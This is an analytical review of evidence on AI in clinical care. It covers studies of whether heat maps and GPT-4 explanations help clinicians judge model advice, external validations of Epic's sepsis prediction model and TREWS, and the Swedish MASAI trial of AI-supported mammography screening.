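*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of image models. About two-thirds had ten or fewer clinicians. The reviewers rated only eight studies at low risk of bias, meaning their design and size made a misleading result less likely.

In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with AI predictions, then with predictions and heat maps. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with predictions and 88.5% with both. The 0.8-point gain with heat maps was not statistically significant, even though the surgeons saw them last and may have improved with practice. When a heat map led a surgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

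Another low-risk study gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations for breast cancer diagnoses, from a confidence score to maps of the tumour's location. Compared with the simplest version, the more detailed ones were harder to understand and lowered accuracy, and they did not affect trust. In a third study, 45 physicians in an emergency department used a model with heat maps while reading chest X-rays for COVID-19. The model was accurate, but even with the heat maps the physicians relied on it too little and did not change their diagnoses.

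Ud Din and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers designed the explanations by hand. Across 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numerical details reduced overreliance. This suggests that the results above were not due only to unfaithful or badly drawn heat maps. In an eye-tracking study, physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. If that is typical, a better picture would not help much, because doctors have no reason to study it more closely when the advice is unsafe.

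Results are more mixed when other kinds of explanation and data are included. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 participants each. Of the 13 that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six (including Jabbour's) found no effect, and two found a decline. In two studies, explanations of wrong advice rightly lowered clinicians' trust in it, but in three others they made wrong advice more damaging.

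### Lay people and physicians judging skin disease

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, report results separately for right and wrong AI advice. Their study, later published in *Nature Medicine*, compared four ways of presenting a model's diagnosis from a photograph of skin. Some participants saw only the diagnosis and the model's confidence in it. Others also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation.

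An image model made the diagnoses. A separate model, GPT-4V (a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images), then wrote explanations supporting whatever the image model had predicted. The explanations therefore could not show a reader how the image model had reached its answer.

The first experiment asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each judged 12 photographs, of which the AI classified 10 correctly. Average accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it. The participants would have reached 83.3% by copying every AI prediction.

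| Change in lay accuracy, in percentage points | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Compared with a prediction alone, the written explanation increased both the gain from right advice and the loss from wrong advice by about half. People seem to have followed the advice more without getting better at judging it, as in the second row of the invented example. The written explanation had the best overall results only because five in six predictions were right. The extra harm from written explanations when the AI was wrong was statistically significant, but the overall differences between the four formats were not.

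Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, low-quality written explanations still persuaded lay people more than low-quality heat maps or similar images did. In one case, the AI wrongly labelled a harmless but irregular mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves. Asymmetry is a real warning sign for melanoma, so the explanation sounded right to someone who didn't know that harmless moles can also be irregular. When the AI was wrong, written explanations also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

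The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, and the AI was right about 79% of the time. Without AI, the physicians listed the correct disease first in 11.5% of cases. AI advice raised this by about 21 percentage points on average. Explanations did not add to the gain. It was 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with the written explanation, but this difference was also not significant.

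Xu and colleagues found that wrong advice had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, and concluded that the physicians had resisted it. The evidence is weak because their accuracy without AI was only 11.5%, so it could hardly fall. Each physician saw two or three wrong predictions. If that rate applied to those cases, physicians would have got an average of about 0.3 cases right without AI. A physician who replaced her own wrong answer with the AI's wrong answer would also have been overrelying on the AI, but her accuracy would not have changed.

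The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They classed participants as deferential if they were right only in cases where the AI was right, and found more deferential participants among the students than among the physicians. This fits the idea that training helps people resist bad advice, but the measure also counts anyone who couldn't have identified the diseases the AI got wrong even without its advice. In both experiments, deferential participants had been less accurate than the others before they saw any advice.

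The physicians' larger problem may have been not using the AI's advice when it was right. The AI was right in 79% of cases, but even with its help, the physicians put the correct disease first in only about a third of cases and included it among their three answers in about 60%.

Written explanations did help the physicians judge their own answers. Without AI, their confidence was barely correlated with their accuracy (0.08). With written explanations the correlation was 0.49, and the benefit remained even when the AI was wrong. Xu and colleagues call this confidence calibration, but a correlation shows only that physicians tended to be more confident when they were more accurate. A group that was always 20 points too confident could have the same correlation. The result could still matter in practice, because a physician who knows which of her answers are doubtful can ask a dermatologist.

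The co-author Orson Xu explains the difference between the two groups in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. Xu says that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the explanation against their training, while lay people use it to form an opinion. This is plausible, but the two experiments used different tasks, and the physicians' low baseline makes Xu's account hard to test.

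### Whether the AI or the clinician goes first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's prediction. Half made their own diagnosis first and then saw the AI's, while the other half saw it from the start. To give both groups the same number of attempts, the researchers later hid the prediction from the second group and asked them to reconsider.

The order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either experiment, but it may have affected deference. Among lay people, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 percentage points higher when the AI's output came first, though this difference was not significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, with written explanations. But the 153 physicians were divided among eight combinations of format and order, with about 19 in each, so that increase amounts to three or four people.

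The researchers recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. But Jackson and colleagues found one study that compared the two orders, and clinicians in it performed better when they saw the AI's recommendation first. Earlier research also found that suggestions from diagnostic software improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards.

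These findings are compatible if people give more weight to whatever they see first. Showing the AI's advice first would then help when the AI is more accurate than the clinician and hurt when it is less accurate. A hospital would need to compare their accuracy before choosing an order, and the best order might differ between a specialist and a trainee. Asking clinicians to decide first also records what they would have done without the AI, so the hospital could count how often the advice corrected an error and how often it caused one.

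### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

The large experiment most favourable to explanations tested written reasoning on specialists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. The cases came from a teaching series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and each combined a short description with at least one CT or MRI image.

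A control group of 24 radiologists worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

- A *standard output*, which gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation (24 radiologists).
- A *differential diagnosis*, which listed the five most likely conditions in order, with a short justification for each (30 radiologists).
- A *chain of thought*, which set out the reasoning step by step and ended with one diagnosis (23 radiologists).

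Radiologists who saw GPT-4's chain of thought were 12.2 points more accurate than the control group, which had no AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the standard output. Radiologists who saw the standard output or the differential diagnosis were not significantly more accurate than the control group. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors.

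At least part of the gain has a simpler possible explanation, because asking a language model to reason step by step often changes its answer as well as its presentation. GPT-4's diagnosis was right in 16 of 20 cases (80%) when it wrote a chain of thought and in 15 (75%) when it gave the standard output. One extra right answer could raise the accuracy of radiologists who followed it by up to 5 points, which is most of the 7.2-point difference. The result is also statistically fragile. Its confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points, and after the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills, the advantage over the standard output was no longer significant at the 5% level.

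Spitzer and colleagues checked for this problem in two ways and got conflicting results. The chain of thought still did better in a regression that adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was right. But it had no significant effect when they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. They point out that this second check leaves out the cases in which AI support made the most difference.

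The second check seems the better test of whether reading the reasoning helped. It leaves out cases in which one group of radiologists received better advice than another, and those cases can't show which format made the same advice easier to judge. But it uses fewer cases, so it may have missed a modest benefit. The experiment is fair evidence that GPT-4 gave better advice when it reasoned step by step, but only weak evidence that radiologists benefited from seeing the steps.

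The researchers also recorded how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. When GPT-4 was right, they agreed in 91% to 94% of cases after reading a chain of thought and in 81% to 90% after reading the standard output. When it was wrong, they agreed in 30% of cases after reading a chain of thought and in 25% to 31% after reading the standard output. The chain of thought therefore didn't make them more likely to reject a wrong diagnosis.

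Accepting more right advice without accepting more wrong advice would still be a gain, but GPT-4 was not always right about the same cases in each format. The radiologists also seem not to have checked the steps closely. When GPT-4 reached a right diagnosis through faulty reasoning, they agreed with it in 94% of cases, compared with 91% when the reasoning was sound. The reasoning a language model states also may not be how it reached its answer.

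This experiment and Xu's both used GPT-4-generation models, which newer models have surpassed. A more accurate model would leave fewer wrong answers for clinicians to catch. But it might also explain its wrong answers more persuasively, and clinicians who had seldom seen it fail might check it less. Neither experiment can show how these effects would balance.

### Explanations that offer alternatives

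In the radiology experiment, listing five possible diagnoses seems to have increased overreliance, even though doctors use differential diagnoses to avoid settling on one answer too early. When the first condition on GPT-4's list was wrong, radiologists chose it anyway in 63% to 80% of cases, more than twice as often as they accepted a wrong diagnosis in the other two formats. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of conditions that aren't on it.

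Two small studies in the imaging review had more success by having clinicians make comparisons. In one, ten clinicians saw arguments for and against a diagnosis. In the other, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases instead of a heat map, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Of the six studies that tested safety directly, only these two found a clear benefit.

Ud Din and colleagues consider explanations based on examples more promising than heat maps. Their strongest evidence is an experiment in which 118 participants liked and trusted counterfactual images more than two kinds of heat map. But the participants were not experts, and their preference and trust don't show that the images made them more accurate. In Xu's experiment, lay people were slightly more likely to follow wrong advice when they saw images similar to the case than when they saw only the AI's prediction. All of those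 images had the diagnosis that the AI had predicted, so they gave evidence only for that diagnosis. Also showing the closest matches for the rival diagnosis might be a fairer test of explanations based on examples.

### What clinicians say and what they do

Clinicians generally say that they want explanations. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 57 clinicians in intensive care and emergency medicine at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Of these, 45 (79%) agreed that understanding an AI's outputs increases trust, and the same number agreed that overreliance puts patients at risk. Seven of the 11 clinicians interviewed preferred recommendations that linked to evidence. The survey is small, and 35 respondents had never used AI in clinical practice, so many were describing what they expected to want.

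Other surveys and experiments have found that explanations usually make clinicians feel better about a system. Of the 33 imaging studies that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it. Of the six that measured safety directly, for instance by including cases where the AI was wrong, two found a benefit and two found harm. In one of the studies that found harm, ten clinicians followed 86% of the AI's predictions, although the researchers had deliberately included wrong ones.

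Stated trust, reliance and accuracy can therefore change independently. Questionnaires measure clinicians' opinions of a system in general, but reliance consists of decisions about individual patients, which also depend on how sure the clinician is of her own diagnosis. Jackson and colleagues report that clinicians with less confidence in their first answer were more likely to switch to the AI's. A doctor who distrusts a system can still follow it when she can't make a diagnosis herself, and a doctor who thinks highly of it can ignore it when she is sure of her own. How reliance affects accuracy depends on how often the AI is right and whether the doctor can recognise when it is wrong.

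An explanation can also change how clinicians feel without changing how well they decide. In one low-risk imaging study, 27 ophthalmologists often thought they understood explanations better than they did. The radiologists in Spitzer's experiment rated the three formats as about equally helpful, although their accuracy differed between formats. In Xu's experiment, physicians became significantly more confident only when they saw heat maps or written explanations, but a prediction without an explanation raised their accuracy at least as much. These are cases of intrinsic trust in Kelly's looser sense, in which clinicians feel they understand.

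Jackson and colleagues recommend measuring attitudes, decisions and performance together, which only five of their 45 studies did. They also want researchers to aim for appropriate trust, where clinicians accept advice only when they should. This is close to Jacovi's warranted trust, and the experiments that include both a good and a bad model come closest to testing it. In Jabbour's experiment, the heat maps changed greatly when the model became worse, but the clinicians' decisions did not change enough to protect their patients.

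If explanations don't expose a bad model, clinicians might still detect it from their patients' outcomes. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, without showing any explanations. They asked 105 physicians to treat 60 imaginary patients with a new drug for an imaginary disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as hardly sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. After each decision, the physician learned whether that patient had recovered.

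The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, on a scale where the correct answer was 50 for both. Their stated views on the AI's reliability did not predict how they used the drug, although most of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed found a link between attitudes to AI and acceptance of its advice. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and the physicians did not realise this.

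The physicians' choices made the labels look accurate. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive would recover, compared with about 14 of the other 30. A physician who remembered only how many patients recovered in each group would conclude that the AI had been right. To see the mistake, she would have to compare only the patients she had treated, who recovered equally often in both groups.

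## The Epic sepsis model and its test outside the vendor

Doctors who can't judge a model from their own cases depend on someone else's test of it. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted Epic Systems' sepsis model before anyone independent of the company had published a test of it. Epic sells electronic health record software, which hospital staff use to store results, write notes and order treatment. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, 56% of American hospitals and health systems used this software. Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and released it in 2018 as part of this software. Hospitals that used Epic's software therefore already had the program and data they needed for a sepsis alert, which probably explains much of the model's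 spread.

The first version of the Epic sepsis model was a logistic regression. Every 15 minutes it used the patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100, and each hospital chose the score that would trigger an alert. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* traces these figures to the company's internal documents and to data it reported with researchers at other health systems. A hospital that relied on these figures had extrinsic trust in the model, based on the vendor's evaluation.

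### The test at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a stay as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if the patient had a diagnosis code for sepsis and showed two signs of widespread inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours of each other. About 7% of stays met at least one of these definitions.

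The AUC was 0.63, so the model had at most half the advantage over chance that Epic had reported. Michigan Medicine had set its alert threshold at 6, with these results:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of all stays and still missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Its sensitivity was 33% and its specificity 83%. A specificity of 83% may sound respectable, but only 12% of the alerts were right. The positive predictive value follows from sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition:

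PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

PPV = (0.33 × 0.066) / (0.33 × 0.066 + 0.17 × 0.934) = 0.12

In 1,000 hospital stays, about 66 patients have sepsis, and the model flags 22 of them. It also flags 159 (17%) of the 934 patients without sepsis. So 22 of the 181 flagged patients have sepsis, and staff have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one who does.

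Most of the alerts are false because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 14 to one. Even if the model caught all 66 cases, 71% of its alerts would still be false at its specificity of 83%. For half the alerts to be right at the original sensitivity, the specificity would have to be nearly 98%.

The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who didn't have sepsis, was 95%. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because 93% of all patients didn't have sepsis. A patient without an alert had a 5.4% risk of sepsis, compared with 6.6% for the average patient.

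Many of the correct alerts gave doctors no information they needed. Of the 843 septic patients whom the model flagged, 660 received antibiotics in time anyway, which leaves 183 whom an alert might have helped, or one for every 38 alerts. Staff who get this many false alarms tend to stop responding to alerts. A 2026 commentary, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

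Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich), the company said that the threshold was low and would suit a rapid response team that wanted to assess many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses should use a higher one. It also said the model would probably have caught the 183 patients, whom doctors might have missed.

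A higher threshold would cut the false alarms, but the model already misses two-thirds of the cases and would then miss more. The AUC would also stay at 0.63. Epic's point about the 183 patients is stronger. Assessing 38 people to help one may be worthwhile if each assessment takes a nurse two minutes, but hardly if each leads to blood tests and antibiotics.

### Alerts that came after the doctor's suspicion

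In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who worked on the Michigan study, gave two reasons for the gap between the results. Epic had identified sepsis from billing records, and billing practices differ between hospitals and departments. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Singh said that Epic had in effect trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

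Singh criticized Epic for using a definition that mattered little to hospitals or patients, but did not say its analysis was wrong. In the terms of Jacovi and colleagues, Epic had tested the wrong contract. Hospitals wanted a warning about patients whose sepsis nobody had noticed yet, but a model could pass Epic's test without giving one.

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. At one o'clock the model processes the orders and its score jumps. At three the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A researcher who counts every score before three o'clock will credit the model with a warning two hours ahead, although the doctor acted an hour before the score rose.

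Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's accuracy came from such cases. They studied 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. For each stay, they took the model's highest score before a cut-off time, and they repeated the analysis with different cut-offs. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which they treated as a sign that a clinician already suspected sepsis.

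| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first of these orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, an alert was about as likely to be right as picking a patient at random. The middle row is close to the 2021 result, so even that study had counted some alerts that came too late as successes. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria.

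The order for a blood culture mattered most. When the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors ordered a culture, regardless of other orders, the AUC was 0.53, compared with 0.61 when they used the order for fluids as the cutoff. This makes sense because doctors often order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis.

Part of the fall occurs because any model does worse with less information. Septic patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on file at the earliest cut-off and 79 by the time they met the criteria. To separate this effect from that of using doctors' orders, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, leaving out everything that doctors had ordered. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The missing information may therefore account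 for more than half of the Epic model's drop, and its use of doctors' orders for much of the rest.

Using the highest score also affects these figures. Septic patients met the criteria after a median of five hours, while other patients stayed for a median of 86 hours and had far more chances to reach a high score, so the 0.47 may be somewhat too low. Counting scores up to discharge gives septic patients more chances instead, because they stay about three times as long, so the 0.87 is probably too high. The comparison model had the same disadvantage, but its performance fell less.

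Epic responded to this study by saying that other organisations had used the same model in different workflows and published evidence that it improved patients' outcomes (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Becker's Hospital Review). That is possible, since an alert that gives one doctor no new information may still bring a nurse or pharmacist to the bedside sooner. But Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

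Tests at other hospitals gave very uneven results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three studies and got an AUC of 0.65, but the individual results differed so much that the average is a poor guide to how the model performs at any one hospital. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested the model in two county emergency departments and found a sensitivity of 14.7% and a positive predictive value of 7.6% (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*). Half the alerts for septic patients came after the sepsis had begun. In *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Malcom describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, which are the hospitals that most need a good alert.

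The model's behaviour could also change even if its formula stayed the same. Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the number of alerts jumped at 24 hospitals when COVID-19 arrived, even though they had fewer patients. Because of this distribution shift, a hospital that had tested the model in 2019 would have needed to test it again.

### The second version

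Epic revised the model in 2022. According to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, it made three changes, each addressing one of the criticisms. Epic began recommending that the model be trained on each hospital's own data before use, adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and made the model rely less on antibiotic orders.

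The new definition, Sepsis-3, requires a suspected infection and a marked worsening in organ function. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* said that Sepsis-3 had not existed when Epic developed the first model. Version 2 also takes a different form. It combines many decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, so nobody can read it as a list of weights.

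In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Each system had trained version 2 on its own past patients and was using it for live alerts, while version 1 ran without sending alerts. The researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

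| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC before sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians' first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Median warning before clinicians' first order, in hours | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

Version 2 outperformed version 1 at every site. The comparison in the second row matters most, because version 1 had failed it and version 2's performance dropped only slightly. Version 2 often gave a high score before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, so its scores didn't just reflect what clinicians already suspected.

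Most of the alerts are still false. A hospital also can't borrow another hospital's threshold. At Michigan, the model needed a threshold of 14 to find 60% of cases, so Emory's threshold of 37 would catch far fewer there.

The sensitivity figure excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour and had no blood count available, because Epic advises against using scores from that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, it gave a usable warning for about 42% of all cases.

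The new definition still depends on what doctors do, because the researchers counted an infection as suspected only if a clinician had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody ever recognised would count as healthy, and an alert for that patient would count as false. Conversely, an alert may prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that make a patient count as septic. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch to version 2, which suggests that this second problem was small.

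Sepsis-3 may also date the onset too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. A model that predicts this onset two hours ahead could therefore still be five hours behind the clinicians, although they may spot sepsis more easily in a short account than on a busy ward.

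Results for version 2 also depend on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Dutta, McMurry and Tasi tested the model against several definitions and found moderate performance and many false positives, with accuracy and warning time varying considerably. A single AUC therefore cannot measure how good the model is, and a hospital has to choose the definition that fits what it wants the alert to do.

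Neither study measured whether version 2 saves lives. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. More than 100 organisations still used version 1, four years after the first Michigan study.

### The Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System

There is some evidence about deaths for a rival system, the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS). Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes a prospective evaluation of TREWS by Roy Adams and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, in five hospitals over two years. When TREWS raised an alert, it prompted a clinician to record whether the patient had sepsis.

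*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, reports that among 6,877 patients with sepsis, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the others (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). This is a relative reduction of 18.7%, which implies death rates of roughly 14% and 18%. The researchers adjusted these figures for other differences between the patients.

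This does not prove that the alerts saved anyone, because patients were not randomly assigned to a quick or slow response. Doctors chose which alerts to confirm quickly, and their reasons may be related to patients' chances of survival. Suppose the alert makes no difference to 1,000 patients with obvious sepsis, of whom 12% die, or to 1,000 with unclear signs, of whom 20% die. Doctors confirm the alert within three hours for 75% of the obvious cases but only 40% of the unclear ones.

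| | Obvious cases | Confusing cases | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed within three hours | 750 | 400 | 170 | 14.8% |
| Not confirmed within three hours | 250 | 600 | 150 | 17.6% |

Quick confirmation appears to lower the death rate by almost three percentage points, even though the alert did nothing. Statistical adjustment can remove this difference only if the records identify the confusing cases. A quiet ward could have the same effect, since its staff would both answer alerts and give antibiotics and fluids sooner. The bias could also run the other way, if doctors responded fastest to the patients who looked closest to death. A trial that randomly gave the alert to some wards and not others would avoid these problems. It would also test whether having the alert helps patients, which is more useful to know and which the comparison by response time cannot test, because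 all of its patients were treated with TREWS in place.

TREWS seems to have interrupted staff less. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports 31,591 alerts in 469,419 encounters, or about 7%, compared with 18% for the Epic model at Michigan. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those, and the system's sensitivity was 82%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Epic's, because clinicians confirmed sepsis after seeing the alerts, and the hospitals and the definition of sepsis were different. After feedback from clinicians, the developers also made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting, which should make alerts more accurate but later.

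*Human–machine teaming* is mainly an interview study of clinicians who used TREWS. They described it as a partner that supported their judgement without replacing it. Few understood machine learning in any depth. They came to trust TREWS because they had used it, experts had endorsed it, there was evidence that it had been validated, and it left the decision to them.

Most of this is extrinsic trust, and Jacovi and colleagues call the experts' endorsement "expert proxy". But clinicians could have trusted the first Epic model for the same reasons, since their hospital had chosen it and its maker had reported good results. The interviews show how trust arose, while whether it was warranted depends on the evidence behind the endorsement.

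*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* credits much of TREWS's success to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design it. It acknowledges that the two systems also differed in their training data, the outcome they predicted and the support hospitals gave them. With so many differences between only two systems, it is hard to judge how much the clinicians' involvement in the design helped.

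### Whether reading the model would have exposed the fault

Epic told Fierce Healthcare that administrators at its customers could see the first model's full formula and all its inputs. Kamran and colleagues note that these inputs included antibiotics. Anyone who saw antibiotics on the list could have asked why they would predict sepsis, and the likely answer is that a doctor who orders them already suspects it. A hospital could have asked this without any patient data in 2018, three years before the Michigan study appeared.

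Nobody could have judged from the inputs alone how serious the fault was. Doctors also give antibiotics for infections that have not become sepsis, and those patients are at higher risk of it, so antibiotic orders might have been a useful input. Removing them might not have fixed the model, because the comparison model used no orders and was still hardly better than chance before treatment. Someone had to compare the times of scores and orders in thousands of records to learn that the warnings were worthless at Michigan.

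A hospital also could not tell from the formula that Epic had defined sepsis by billing records and dated it to the doctor's intervention. It could learn this only from an account of how Epic had built the model. Such an account would have been more useful than the weights, because it would have shown that the reported AUC did not measure how well the model predicted the clinical onset of sepsis.

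Testing at another hospital would not have been enough either. Kamran and colleagues point out that other institutions had found strong performance when they counted scores from the whole stay. With that method, Michigan would also have found an AUC of 0.87, higher than Epic claimed, and might have concluded that the model was excellent.

An editorial published with the 2021 study warned that more complex models might make local validation impossible. Version 2 is more complex, yet four health systems have validated it without having to inspect its decision trees. They needed the model's scores, the patients' outcomes and the times of the doctors' orders, which a hospital running the model already has in its records.

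## Randomised trials of AI in breast screening

The TREWS results were hard to interpret because doctors chose which alerts to answer quickly, a problem that randomisation avoids. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned more than 100,000 Swedish women to screening with or without Transpara, an opaque deep-learning model that looks for cancer in mammograms (X-rays of the breast). The trial team could test Transpara without seeing its code, which is a trade secret of its Dutch maker, ScreenPoint Medical.

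### How the Swedish trial worked

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for screening every 18 months to two years. Normally two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, because the second finds some cancers that the first misses. Most women don't have cancer, so most of these readings find none, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. The trial tested whether software could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader.

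*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in which the hospital's image archive randomly assigned each woman to AI-supported screening or standard double reading after a radiographer had taken her images. Neither the woman nor the radiographer knew the woman's group, but the radiologists did because they had to see the software's output. The same 16 radiologists read images from both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's images to read.

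In the AI group, Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but the radiologists read the images before turning the marks on. The archive also flagged the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, and the radiologists had instructions to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

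Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence the radiologists. They expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women if they knew that cancer was rare among low-scoring examinations, and to miss fewer cancers if they knew it was common among high-scoring ones. The trial therefore tested the software and the radiologists together.

### Cancers found and readings saved

The first analysis was a safety check. The researchers could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. The radiologists found 244 cancers among 39,996 women in the AI group (6.1 per 1,000) and 203 among 40,024 in the control group (5.1 per 1,000). The ratio of the two rates was 1.2 (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.5), so the increase could have been due to chance.

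*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the results for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the trial's main outcome, interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before a woman's next screening, or within two years of her last screening.

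| | AI-supported | Double reading | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) | 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
| False positives | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) | 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | |
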